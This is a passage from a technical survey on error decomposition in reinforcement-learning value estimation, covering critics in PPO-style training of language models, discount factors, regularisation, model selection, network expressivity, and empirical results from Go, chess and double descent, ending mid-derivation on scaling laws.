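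VinePPO replaces the critic with nine fresh completions from each intermediate step. The average reward of these completions has no approximation error, because it does not come from a function class. Its estimation error is p(1 − p)/9 for a step with success probability p. The sampled averages were within 0.05 of the true value 70 to 90% of the time, probably because many steps have values near 0 or 1. If p is 0.5, the nearest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9, and both miss by more than 0.05.

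Sampling made each training iteration take up to twice as long for a model with 7 billion parameters and up to five times as long for one with 1.1 billion. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy sooner overall, by a factor of 1.5 for the larger model and 3 for the smaller one. Longer answers require more sampling because every evaluated step needs its own completions.

Why are the critics inaccurate? Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that their predictions stay nearly flat over the course of an answer even where the true value jumps. One cause they propose is that every token in an answer has the same training target, the final reward R. If v_t is the prediction at token t and v̄ is the average prediction over the T tokens, the loss for one answer is

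(1/T) Σ (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (v_t − v̄)²

and the last term penalises any variation within the answer. This cannot be the whole explanation. Averaged over all possible answers, the loss is still lowest at the true values, so with enough data a sufficiently rich critic would learn the jumps. But an answer of 1,000 tokens provides 1,000 training examples and only one independent outcome, so the effective sample is much smaller than it looks. Li and colleagues also found that neighbouring tokens produce nearly identical updates. Training the critic on only three well-separated tokens per answer reduced its squared error by 36%, 11% and 21% at points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through.

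Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, attribute the problem to approximation error. They trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the values of one fixed policy, and the larger critics were not reliably more accurate. They argue that some value functions require more sequential computation than a network can do in one pass, whatever its width. Critics that wrote out their reasoning before giving a score had lower errors at every size, and their errors fell as size increased. However, the ordinary critics' errors varied sharply between random seeds. Approximation error cannot vary with the seed, so some of the error must come from estimation or optimisation.

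In full training runs, the reasoning critic led to an average score of 51.9% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for VC-PPO and 50.2% for GRPO. The improvement is modest for a method that needs about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as standard PPO.

A critic can also become more accurate by seeing information that the policy lacks, such as the correct answer. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) shows that with λ = 1 this adds no bias, as long as the extra information does not depend on the token being evaluated. In all four of the paper's experiments the better-informed critic beat an ordinary one, most clearly on Sudoku, where it saw the solved grid. The paper also proposes a baseline that mixes the critic's prediction with the average reward of the other answers in the group. The critic's weight is chosen so that the mixture best predicts the observed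 rewards, which gives a poor critic little influence.

### Where the choice stands in 2026

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, offer the most systematic comparison so far, with more than 1,200 training runs. If g is the ideal policy update and ĝ_B is an estimate from a batch of B runs, then

E‖ĝ_B − g‖² = ‖bias‖² + V/B

where V here is the variance from a single run. A larger batch reduces only the variance. PPO's critic lowers V but introduces bias when λ is below 1, so PPO should do better with small batches and GRPO should catch up as batches grow.

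The results mostly followed this prediction. On maths problems, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 answers. With batches of 1,024 or more, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. On longer tasks, in which a model operates a computer through a command line, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. Heavily bootstrapped PPO lost its lead soonest. In a simulated running task with 200 steps, PPO with little bootstrapping was still ahead at 65,536 runs per batch.

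The critic saves computation only when batches are small. In the command-line tasks, PPO with 128 runs per batch matched GRPO with 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 runs, GRPO matched PPO while using 18 to 29% less computation. Wei and colleagues gave their language-model critics both pretraining and privileged information, so a critic without these might do worse. They also used only one training seed for the command-line tasks.

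Critic-free training is still the usual choice for reasoning models, according to *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), but critics have become more common again where each run is long and takes a lot of compute. In such tasks, group sampling delays each update until the slowest run in the group finishes, as Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. In *Li²SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with a simplified critic method that uses one run per prompt and no critic pretraining. GRPO did better on single-turn reasoning, and the critic method did better on tasks with many turns.

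A more carefully designed critic can also compete on reasoning. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) reports results that match or exceed those of group-based methods with a single answer per prompt, though the comparison leaves out the computation used by the critic. However, training on a single answer per prompt does not strictly require a critic. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts the average reward of the whole batch, and training stayed stable for 6,000 updates on a small model.

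### The discount factor as a regulariser

A learner may do better by planning with a smaller discount factor γ than the one in the problem's definition. Suppose action A gives an immediate reward 1 higher than action B. Afterwards, both lead to the same endless stream of rewards, with independent normal noise of variance 1 at every step. The agent tries each action ten times and picks the one with the higher average return. With γ = 0.99, noise from later steps often outweighs the difference, and the agent picks A only 62% of the time. With γ = 0.9, it picks A 84% of the time.

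Now suppose that B also leads to an extra reward of 3 after 20 steps. At the true discount factor of 0.99, this reward is worth 2.45 and B is the better action. At 0.9 it is worth only 0.36, so the agent will prefer A no matter how much data it collects.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) analysed this trade in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. Their agent estimates the transition probabilities from n samples of each state and action, and then computes the best policy for the estimated environment with a discount factor γ no larger than the true one, γ_eval. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss from using this policy is at most

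[1/(1 − γ_eval) − 1/(1 − γ)] R_max + 2R_max/(1 − γ)² · √( log(2|S||A||Π_γ|/δ) / (2n) )

The bracketed term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, and the rest is estimation error. Π_γ is the set of policies that would be optimal for some possible transition probabilities, given the known rewards. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so, barring ties, the set contains a single policy. The set grows as γ increases, so lowering γ has the same effect as choosing from a smaller class of policies.

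They tested this on randomly generated environments with ten states and two actions, with γ_eval at 0.99. With few samples, the loss was lowest at an intermediate γ and rose on either side. As the number of samples increased, the best γ moved towards 0.99. The bound predicts this pattern but is too loose for choosing γ. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces the multiplier on the estimation term from 20,000 to 200, but the term for the error caused by lowering γ becomes 90 R_max. That is close to 100 R_max, the most that any policy can lose in total.

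When the targets are bootstrapped, lowering the discount factor also reduces the multiplier on the approximation error, and this helps even when data is plentiful.

### Coarser descriptions of the state

State abstraction means treating several different situations as one. A robot that sees one of five possible images at each step could base its value estimates on the latest image, the last two or the last three. This gives 5, 25 or 125 summaries, each with its own value to estimate. If the noise variance σ² is 25 and the returns are spread evenly over the summaries, the estimation error is again σ²d/n, where d is the number of summaries. Suppose the approximation errors are 2, 0.5 and 0.

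| Images remembered | Total error, 1,000 returns | Total error, 10,000 returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.13 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 3.13 | 0.31 |

With 1,000 returns, remembering the third image does more harm than good, although it is the only option that allows an exact value function.

François-Lavet and colleagues, whose bound on the bias from a coarse summary appeared earlier, found the same pattern for the quality of the agent's decisions. In the 2019 journal version of their paper, they generated random environments in which the agent sees only part of the state, and compared policies that used shorter or longer histories. Longer histories gave better policies only when the agent had enough recorded runs. Their overfitting bound grows with the logarithm of the number of policies, and so roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of summaries. It also assumes n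 samples of each summary-action pair, so the total data required grows even faster with the number of summaries.

With bootstrapped targets, abstraction is riskier than this example suggests, because it creates the aliasing that Amortila and colleagues analysed.

### Penalties on the weights

A penalty keeps the full class but biases the learner towards part of it. Ridge regression, for example, adds β times the squared length of the weight vector to the average squared error. This gives the same solution as restricting the class to weight vectors up to a certain length, and a larger β corresponds to a smaller maximum length.

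For uncorrelated features with a mean square of 1, ridge regression multiplies each least-squares weight by 1/(1 + β). With d features, n returns and true weights w, the expected excess risk is

(σ²d/n + β²‖w‖²) / (1 + β)²

In the earlier example with σ² = 25, d = 20 and n = 1,000, the error without a penalty was 0.5. If ‖w‖² is 2, the best β is 0.25, which lowers the error to 0.40. If ‖w‖² is 20, the same β raises the error to 1.12. In general, the best β is σ²d/(n‖w‖²), which shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

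With bootstrapping, a penalty can also stop the iteration from diverging. In the two-state example where fitted value iteration diverges, each round multiplies the weight by 5.4/5 = 1.08. Adding βw² to the sum of squared errors over the two states changes the multiplier to 5.4/(5 + β), so the iteration converges for any β above 0.4. It converges to the right answer only because the true values are zero. In other problems, pulling each round's estimate towards zero introduces an error that carries into the next round's targets.

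### Choosing between value functions

In ordinary regression, the programmer would choose all these settings by comparing errors on held-out data. The same method works for a fixed policy if the held-out data are returns from that policy, because the noise in the returns adds the same amount to every candidate's error. For the best policy, or for a policy that did not collect the data, such returns are usually unavailable.

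The obvious substitute for value error is the squared difference between f(s) and r + γf(s′) on held-out transitions. This quantity is a weak guide to value error, and it also includes the variance of the target, which differs between candidates. Suppose a robot goes from a hallway through one of two doors with equal probability. One door leads to a reward of 10 and the other to 0, after which the run ends. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 4.5 for the hallway and 10 and 0 for the doors. The true value function has a held-out error of 10.1, averaged over the two steps of a run, all from target variance. A function that gives the doors values of 7.76 and 2.24 has an error of 5.6. The wrong function would still be chosen with more held-out data, because the measure favours functions that vary little between possible next states.

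*Model Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand and Szepesvári, 2011) removes this bias with an extra regression. For each candidate Q, the method estimates the Bellman update TQ by fitting a separate function to the targets built from Q. It then measures the distance between Q and this fit, and adds a penalty for the possible error of the fit. In the hallway, the extra regression averages over the two doors, so the true value function has an error close to zero and the method selects it. Farahmand and Szepesvári prove that the Bellman error of the selected candidate is at most a constant multiple of the lowest among the candidates, plus a term that vanishes as the data grow. The guarantee needs a valid bound on the error of the extra regression, and it covers Bellman error, not value error.

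*Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Tucker and colleagues, 2022) presents ModBE, an algorithm for choosing among nested function classes. ModBE takes a function from a smaller class and compares how well that class and a larger one fit the function's Bellman updates. It rejects the smaller class if the larger one fits better by more than estimation error could explain. The loss of the final policy depends on the complexity of the smallest complete class, almost as if that class had been known in advance. The data must cover the relevant states, and at least one class must be complete.

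Poor data coverage limits what any selection method can achieve. In *Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization* (2022), Lee and colleagues studied one-step decisions with linear classes, where model selection must balance approximation error, estimation error and how well the data cover the actions a policy would take. They proved that no algorithm can match the best balance of all three, although near-optimal guarantees are possible for any two. A larger class may contain a better policy, but if that policy relies on actions that are rare in the data, the data cannot show whether it is better.

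## How large a network a value function needs, and how much data the theory then asks for

The more complicated the true value function is, the larger the hypothesis class has to be. Even a simple environment can have a complicated value function, because the value adds up the consequences of many steps and each step can add detail. A network that captures this detail needs more weights, and therefore more data.

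### A simple environment with a complicated value function

In *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Luo and Ma (2019) constructed an extreme case with one state variable and two actions. The state s is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary as 0.s₁s₂s₃… Let H = 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter.

- Action 0 doubles s and drops the whole-number part, which moves every binary digit one place to the left.
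- Action 1 does the same, then adds 2^(−H), and costs 2(γ^(H−1) − γ^H).
- The agent receives a reward of 1 at each step where the first digit is 1.

For either action, a graph of the next state against s has at most three straight pieces. Action 1 adds 2^(−H) to the next state, which changes digit H. With H = 4, for example, action 0 takes 0.10110 to 0.0110, and action 1 takes it to 0.0111. The new 1 reaches the first place four steps after the action and earns a reward, which is worth more than the cost of action 1 whenever H exceeds 3. If the digit was already 1, the addition would turn it into a 0. The best policy therefore takes action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 of s, which becomes digit H of the next state, is 0. That digit alternates between 0 and 1 as s increases, so the policy has 2^(H+1) pieces, which is 2,048 at γ = 0.9 and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ at γ = 0.99.

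Adding up the rewards and costs under this policy gives the optimal value function:

V*(s) = Σ_{h≤H} γ^(h−1) s_h + 2(1 − γ) Σ_{h>H} γ^(h−2) s_h + constant

If s is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, its digits are independent coin flips, and each digit adds a quarter of its squared coefficient to the variance of V*. A class with one number for each of 2^j equal bins captures the first j digits and misses the rest. At γ = 0.9 this gives:

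| Bins | Approximation error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 |
| 32 | 0.31 |
| 1,024 | 0.008 |

Going from one bin to 32 cuts the approximation error here by a factor of less than four, compared with 1,024 in the corridor example, where V was a straight line.

A value function with low error can still lead to bad decisions. Digit H + 1, which determines the best action, changes the value by only 0.08 at γ = 0.9. An agent that ignores this digit and always takes action 0 collects 5.0 on average, compared with 6.4 for the optimal policy.

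Dong and colleagues prove that any piecewise linear policy that earns at least 92% of the optimal reward must have exponentially many pieces in H. The result applies to ReLU networks, in which each node computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum or zero, whichever is larger. With one input and one hidden layer of k nodes, such a network has at most k + 1 linear pieces, and L layers of k nodes give at most (k + 1)^L. A network of fixed depth therefore needs width exponential in H. A network with H layers could imitate H Bellman updates, but Dong and colleagues found such networks hard to train even on a small problem, so the extra depth replaces approximation error with optimisation error.

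An agent that has learned the dynamics can search ahead instead. Looking k steps ahead reduces the number of pieces Q needs by a factor of 2^k, although an exhaustive search has to try 2^k sequences of actions.

Dong and colleagues tested how common such value functions are by generating 1,000 random environments with at most four linear pieces per action and runs of ten steps. In 8.6% of them, the optimal policy had more than 100 pieces. When they used a generator designed to make the dynamics fluctuate more, 68.7% had more than 1,000. In one environment, the optimal policy had 765 pieces and the optimal Q-function about 40,000. Deep Q-learning failed to find a near-optimal policy there, even with 16,384 hidden nodes and a million runs, but succeeded when three steps of lookahead with learned dynamics were added. A network of that width could represent the 765-piece policy but not the Q-function,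 so optimisation error may account for part of the failure.

The dynamics can also be far more complicated than the value function, as when a robot's camera shows a busy street that has no effect on its rewards. Dong and colleagues also looked for realistic tasks whose optimal Q-function is too complicated for a large network, and found none. The tasks they tried included simulated walking and turning a cube in a robot hand.

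### Measuring the same gap with circuits

In *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) measured size by the number of AND, OR and NOT gates in a circuit of fixed depth. In their simplest example, the state is a string of n bits, each action flips the bits at two chosen positions, and only the all-zero string gives a reward. A small circuit can compute both the reward and the next state. But flipping two bits never changes whether the number of ones is odd or even, so a state has a positive value only if that number is even. Fixed-depth circuits need exponentially many gates to check whether it is even.

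Zhu and colleagues prove a similar gap for a broader family, in which a pointer moves through the string and the agent decides whether to flip each bit. Each bit that differs from the target string delays the reward by one step, so the value depends on the number of differing bits, which is also hard for fixed-depth circuits to compute.

These results do not carry over directly to neural networks, because a network's nodes can add their inputs. In the two-flip example, a weighted sum counts the ones, and the value depends only on that count. One hidden layer of about n ReLU nodes can therefore represent the value function exactly, using a piecewise linear function that matches the value at each of the n + 1 possible counts.

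Zhu and colleagues also trained networks with two hidden layers of 32 nodes on five simulated robot tasks. In all five, the error relative to the mean square of the target was much larger for the optimal Q-function than for the next state or the reward. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the "optimal" Q-function was itself produced by a learning algorithm and contains that algorithm's errors. The next state is also usually close to the current one, so a network that copied its input would already have a low relative error.

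### The standard rate for ReLU networks

Theorists usually assume that a value function V is smooth when they work out how much data is needed to learn it. Smoothness α = 1 means that the values of V at two states differ by at most a constant times the distance between the states. With α = 2, the same limit also applies to the slopes of V, and higher values of α limit higher derivatives.

Suppose V has smoothness α and d inputs, each between 0 and 1. Divide the input space into cells of width ε, which makes about ε^(−d) cells. Within a cell, a polynomial of suitable degree matches V to within about ε^α. Up to logarithmic factors, a ReLU network can reproduce these local polynomials with a number of nonzero weights S proportional to the number of cells. Its error is then of order S^(−α/d), and the covering-number argument bounds the estimation error by about S/n. The total squared error is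 of order

S^(−2α/d) + S/n

Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives the best size and the resulting error:

S ∝ n^(d/(2α+d)), with a squared error of order n^(−2α/(2α+d))

For α = 1 and d = 1 this is the n^(−2/3) rate of the corridor. In general, halving the squared error takes 2^(1+d/(2α)) times as much data:

| Inputs (d) | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
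| 10 | 64 | 11 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2⁵¹, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ | 67 million | 64 |

This growth with d is called the curse of dimensionality, and it also affects network size. With d = 100 and α = 1, the best S grows as n^(0.98), which is almost one new weight for every new example.

A different method would not improve the rate, because it has a matching lower bound. Suppose V may or may not have a bump of height ε^α in each cell. Detecting a bump through the noise takes on the order of ε^(−2α) returns from that cell. There are ε^(−d) cells, so the learner needs about ε^(−(2α+d)) returns in total to bring the squared error below ε^(2α). Improving the rate requires a stronger assumption about V, such as the limit on rapid variation in Barron's bound.

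### Structure that reduces the effective dimension

Sparse dependence is one such assumption. *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* (2019) considers functions built in stages, where each part depends on only a few outputs of the previous stage. If every part has smoothness α ≥ 1 and at most t inputs, then t replaces d in the rate. For example, if V is a sum of 100 functions of one sensor reading each, halving the squared error at α = 1 takes 2.8 times as much data instead of 2⁵¹ times. A network can use this structure by computing each part separately and then combining the results, but bins over the raw inputs would gain nothing from it because they divide up all 100 dimensions at once. The theorem still requires the programmer to choose a network size that suits t and α.

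Low intrinsic dimension helps for a similar reason. Suppose the input is a 10,000-pixel image of a robot arm with six joints. The images that can occur form a six-dimensional surface within the space of all possible images, and only the roughly ε^(−6) cells that touch this surface matter. The same calculation therefore applies with d = 6, and halving the squared error at α = 1 takes 16 times as much data. This argument works only if V is smooth along the surface, so that small movements of the arm change the value only slightly.

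### Carrying the rate into deep Q-learning

A deep Q-network (DQN) fits its predictions to bootstrapped targets that come from an earlier, frozen copy of itself, using transitions drawn at random from a large memory. *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* studies an idealised version. In each of K rounds, the learner draws n fresh, independent transitions from a fixed distribution and finds the exact best fit within a class of sparse ReLU networks. The error of one round satisfies

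‖Q_{k+1} − TQ_k‖² ≤ 4D² + C V_max² log N / n

where D is the largest distance from a smooth function to the nearest network in the class, N is the covering number of the class and C is a constant. The error then builds up over the rounds much as in Munos and Szepesvári's analysis. With d state variables and |A| actions, the loss of the final greedy policy is at most of order

φ|A| n^(−α/(2α+d)) / (1 − γ)² + γ^K R_max / (1 − γ)²

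up to logarithmic factors, where φ is a concentrability coefficient. The exponent is half the earlier one because this bound concerns the loss itself and not a squared error. At α = 1, halving the n-dependent part takes 16 times as much data with two state variables and 2¹⁰² times with 100. With 100 state variables, even a million transitions per round reduce the factor n^(−α/(2α+d)) only to 0.87.

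The theorem also assumes a form of completeness: the Bellman update of every network in the class must be smooth, with a fixed bound on its derivatives. As in Munos and Szepesvári's setting, this holds if rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly with the state. The paper argues that the assumption can also hold when transitions are deterministic, but then updates are not smoothed by averaging over next states. In the environment of Dong and colleagues, each update multiplies the slopes of the current estimate by 2γ. At γ = 0.9, slopes grow about 360-fold in ten rounds, so the bound needed on the derivatives can become very large.

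### Modelling the transitions instead of assuming completeness

Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models*, avoid the completeness assumption by learning the environment before the value function. Their method works from a fixed data set split into three parts:

1. Train one diffusion model to generate rewards and another to generate next states, given the current state and action. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into samples that resemble its training data.
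2. For each state and action in the remaining data, generate m rewards and m next states. Averaging over them gives an estimate of the Bellman update of any function Q.
3. Choose the network Q that minimises the average squared difference between Q and its estimated update.

Completeness is unnecessary because the last step compares each function with its own update. Suppose the class contains a function Q̃ that is within ε of Q* everywhere. Since Q* = TQ* and T shrinks the largest difference by γ,

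|Q̃ − TQ̃| ≤ |Q̃ − Q*| + |TQ* − TQ̃| ≤ (1 + γ)ε

So the class only has to approximate Q*, not the updates of its other members. Averaging over m generated next states also reduces the bias from target variance that made the wrong function look better in the hallway example.

The drawback is that the learner has to estimate a whole distribution of next states. With d_x state variables and d_a action variables, Q* has d_x + d_a inputs, but the transition distribution involves 2d_x + d_a variables. For d_x = 10, d_a = 2 and α = 1, halving the squared value error would take 128 times as much data if the generated transitions were already accurate, but it takes 4,096 times as much for the whole procedure. Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound that corresponds to the factor of 128, so a better method might close the gap. Other assumptions about Q* improve the rate of the value-learning stage.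 If Q* has bounded mixed derivatives, for instance, the rate is the same as for a single input, up to logarithmic factors.

The guarantee requires strong conditions. After every state and action, the probability density of every next state must exceed a fixed positive constant, which rules out deterministic environments. The data must cover the states and actions that the target policies reach. At α = 1, the proof also requires the transition density to have bounded derivatives up to order ten in the current state and action. If the reward distribution is equally smooth, so is Q*, and the stated rate is therefore pessimistic for the problems that the theorem covers. The number of steps that the proof allows for generating each sample grows faster than any power of the sample size.

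*Conditional Flow Models for Offline Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that also earn a bonus for varying their actions. It obtains the same rate for the value-learning stage, again without assuming completeness.

Other analyses from 2026 include errors besides approximation and estimation error. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) studies agents that learn state values and use a predictive model to choose actions. Their targets come from the actions they took, including exploratory ones. If two actions are worth 1 and 0 and the agent acts at random 10% of the time, the target averages 0.95 instead of 1, however large the network and the data set. The paper's bound has separate terms for exploration, fitting, the reuse of old transitions, target construction, replay and action selection.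 *Schrödinger-Föllmer Actor-Critic* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates the critic's error from the errors of fitting a diffusion model as the policy and of simulating it in discrete steps.

### When the critic is still learning its features

Most of these results assume that the learner fits each set of targets almost perfectly before moving to the next, whereas practical algorithms take only a few gradient steps on each set. In *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse a critic with one hidden layer of m ReLU nodes that takes one gradient step per set of targets. The agent explores by choosing actions uniformly at random. In the environments they construct, the Bellman update of any function is a quadratic function of the d state variables, unknown to the learner.

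For the first informative step, they compare updating all the weights with updating only the output weights, which leaves the hidden nodes at their random starting values. In the limit of a wide network and plentiful data, the full update moves the prediction 2(d + 1) times as far towards the quadratic part of the target, or 22 times as far with ten state variables. If v is the value estimate behind the targets and Q⁺ is the critic after the step, then

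‖Q⁺ − Tv‖² = O(R_fit + R_app + R_est)

- R_fit, the fitting term, is the gap in training loss between the critic and the best output weights for its current hidden nodes. It plays the part of optimisation error.
- R_app, the approximation term, is the lowest error that any allowed output weights could achieve with these hidden nodes.
- R_est, the estimation term, depends on the number of records and the capacity of the class.

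Unlike the approximation error of a fixed class, R_app falls with more data, because training produces the hidden nodes. It shrinks roughly as 1/n + 1/b + 1/m, where n is the number of records and b is the number of draws from them in the gradient step. The factor in front grows steeply, as about d⁷, but not exponentially, because the targets are always quadratic. The theorem gives no general bound on R_fit, so good features do not ensure an accurate critic after one step.

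Li and colleagues then analyse training over many steps in a narrower family of problems, where the only reward comes at the last of H stages. The critic for the last stage learns first. Its estimates are still inaccurate when they become targets for the stage before, but they are already useful enough for that stage to start learning. Learning spreads backwards in this way, one stage at a time, while the later stages keep improving. After K gradient steps, the error is at most a term that decays exponentially in K/(Hd) plus sampling and finite-width errors that grow with K. This bound ignores a constant shift at each stage, which does not affect the choice of action. Longer training therefore helps only up to a point, unless the batches and the network grow as well.

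In this family, the difference in value between the two actions also shrinks by a factor of at least 96 with each stage further from the reward. An agent can therefore come close to the best possible return even if its critic ranks the actions wrongly in the early stages.

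## What happens in practice as networks and data sets grow

The bounds so far cover worst cases or idealised training. Board games are well suited to studying how the errors behave in real networks, because researchers can produce millions of labelled positions and measure prediction error directly.

### AlphaGo's value network

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, used a value network to predict the winner from a single position. DeepMind first trained this network on about 29 million positions from 160,000 complete games between strong human players. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on test positions.

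The effective sample was much smaller than the number of positions, because successive positions differ by one stone and share the same label, the final result. A network can therefore lower its training error by memorising each game's result. The layer sizes in *Article Overview Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks*, a set of slides about the system, imply roughly 4 million weights, or about 25 for each independent result. The same problem arises for language model critics when a thousand tokens share one reward.

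DeepMind then generated 30 million games by self-play and took only one position from each. The training error rose to 0.226 and the test error was 0.234. Self-play games may be more or less predictable than human games, so the two test errors are not strictly comparable. But the gap between training and test error shrank from 0.18 to 0.008 with about the same number of positions, which suggests that estimation error fell substantially.

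More self-play would not have removed every error, because the labels show who wins when AlphaGo's own policy plays both sides, and that policy makes mistakes. This is the "double approximation" described in the slides. The network approximates the value of the policy, and that value approximates the value under perfect play.

### Chess predictors of several sizes

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, varied network size and data size together. They took 10 million chess games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which gave 15.3 billion labels. They trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict these labels. The networks play by choosing the move with the highest predicted value, without searching ahead.

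Networks with 7 million or more parameters began to overfit when trained on 10,000 games. No network overfit on 100,000 or a million games, and larger networks generally did better there. The 10,000-game data set has 17 million labels, but they come from only about 590,000 positions, each with about 29 legal moves. A network with 7 million parameters therefore has about 12 parameters per position at 10,000 games and about one at 100,000.

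With all 10 million games, accuracy rose with size throughout:

| Parameters | Puzzles solved | Rating in a tournament between programs |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 88.9% | 2025 |
| 136 million | 94.5% | 2259 |
| 270 million | 95.4% | 2299 |

Training and test loss both fell as the networks grew, so the improvement came from lower approximation error, lower optimisation error or both. The experiment cannot separate the two, because every network trained for the same number of steps and a larger network may learn more per step.

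In two smaller experiments, Ruoss and colleagues compared networks that predicted the value of each move with networks that predicted the value of each position. With data from one million games, the move-value networks solved 83% of puzzles and the position-value networks solved 78%, but the move-value networks had about 30 times as many labels. When both kinds of network had 40 million labels, the move-value networks lost their advantage in playing strength, so that advantage had come from lower estimation error.

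The other experiment varied depth while holding the number of parameters fixed. Networks with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 55%, 41%, 80%, 81% and 80% of puzzles. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to approximation error. The dip at four layers looks more like a training failure than a limit on what the network can represent.

The choice of positions also mattered. Ruoss and colleagues had removed duplicate positions from the data. When positions instead appeared as often as they do in real games, with many repeated openings, puzzle accuracy fell from 83% to 50%. The concentrability coefficient measures this mismatch between training and test distributions.

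Even the largest network was weaker than Stockfish, and some of the difference would remain with any amount of data. The network's input describes the current position but not the earlier moves, so the network, like the robot in front of identical doors, cannot detect whether a move will repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. The labels also omit how long a win will take. Stockfish's forced wins all count as 100%, so even a perfect predictor would give a win in three moves and a win in ten the same value, and the trained networks sometimes made aimless moves in winning positions. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* by training a 2.7-billion-parameter model to output the engine's preferred move as well as the values.

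### Double descent

In the classical account, test error for a fixed training sample follows a U-shaped curve as the class grows, as it did with the bins in the corridor. The overfitting on 10,000 chess games fits this account. But in many models the error peaks near the size at which the model can just fit every training example and then falls again, a pattern called double descent because the error falls twice.

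Linear regression shows why this happens. Suppose there are n returns and d independent Gaussian features with a mean square of 1, and the class contains V. For d below n − 1, the estimation error is σ²d/(n − d − 1), as before. As d approaches n − 1, the denominator approaches zero and the error rises sharply. At d = n, exactly one set of weights fits all the returns, including their noise, and those weights are usually very large.

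Beyond that point, infinitely many sets of weights fit the returns perfectly. Gradient descent that starts from zero converges to the one with the smallest squared length. If w is the true weight vector, the expected error for d above n + 1 is

‖w‖²(1 − n/d) + σ²n/(d − n − 1)

The term with σ² comes from the noise and falls as d grows, because the fit can spread the noise over more features, with a small weight on each. The term with ‖w‖² is the error from choosing small weights. The data determine the weights in only n of the d directions in weight space, and the fit puts zero weight on the rest.

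The table gives the total error for 100 returns with σ² = 25 and ‖w‖² = 100. In one case, V depends on 20 features, and the learner receives those first. In the other, V depends equally on 200 features, and the features the learner lacks act as extra noise.

| Features used | V depends on 20 features | V depends on 200 features |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.3 | 119 |
| 50 | 26 | 177 |
| 90 | 250 | 855 |
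| 110 | 287 | 828 |
| 200 | 75 | 75 |

The error falls again in both columns, but the largest model is best only in the right-hand column. If a few known features determine V, a small model is still far better. So a second descent does not guarantee that a larger model beats a well-chosen small one.

*On Double Descent in Reinforcement Learning with LSTD and Random Features* (Brellmann, Berthier and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern with bootstrapped targets. The features come from a hidden layer with fixed random weights, and LSTD, which solves directly for a self-consistent fit, sets the output weights. In a taxi simulation with 356 states, the 5,000 recorded transitions visited only 310 distinct states, and the true Bellman error peaked at about 310 features. The peak depends on the number of distinct states because revisiting a state produces the same features. On the recorded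 transitions, the Bellman error was already close to its minimum at the peak, so the problem could not be seen in the training error. The error in the values also showed double descent.

The peak disappeared when Brellmann and colleagues increased the penalty on the weights, and also when the data covered every state. Similarly, in ordinary regression, the estimation error at the sampled states is σ²d/n, which has no peak. The error peaks only when the fit has to extrapolate to new states. Changing the discount factor γ from 0 to 0.99 had little effect. Since γ = 0 is ordinary regression on rewards, bootstrapping does not seem to cause the peak. The theory covers a fixed policy and untrained features, so it applies less directly to deep Q-learning.

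Because of double descent, the U-shaped curve is not a general rule, and a larger class does not always have a higher estimation error. The decomposition still holds, since it only adds and subtracts the risk of the best function in the class. In the right-hand column, the approximation error falls steadily from 90 to 0 as the number of features rises from 20 to 200, while the estimation error rises from 29 to 800 at 90 features and then falls to 75.

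The definition of estimation error needs more care past the peak, where many functions fit the sample perfectly. The empirical risk minimiser is then no longer unique, and the estimation error depends on which minimiser the algorithm finds. A training method that found one with larger weights could do much worse with the same function class and data.

The largest chess network had 57 labels per parameter, far more than it could fit exactly, so double descent does not explain why large chess networks do well either.

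### Scaling laws as a measured decomposition

Instead of deriving bounds, researchers can train many networks and fit a curve to their test losses. A common choice is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training examples, and the fit determines the other five numbers. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used this form for language models in 2022 and based it on the decomposition of risk. E is the loss that remains with unlimited parameters and data. A/N^a corresponds to approximation error. B/D^b corresponds to estimation error plus whatever optimisation error remains when training stops.

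If computing cost is proportional to N × D, the loss for a given budget is lowest when

aA/N^a = bB/D^b

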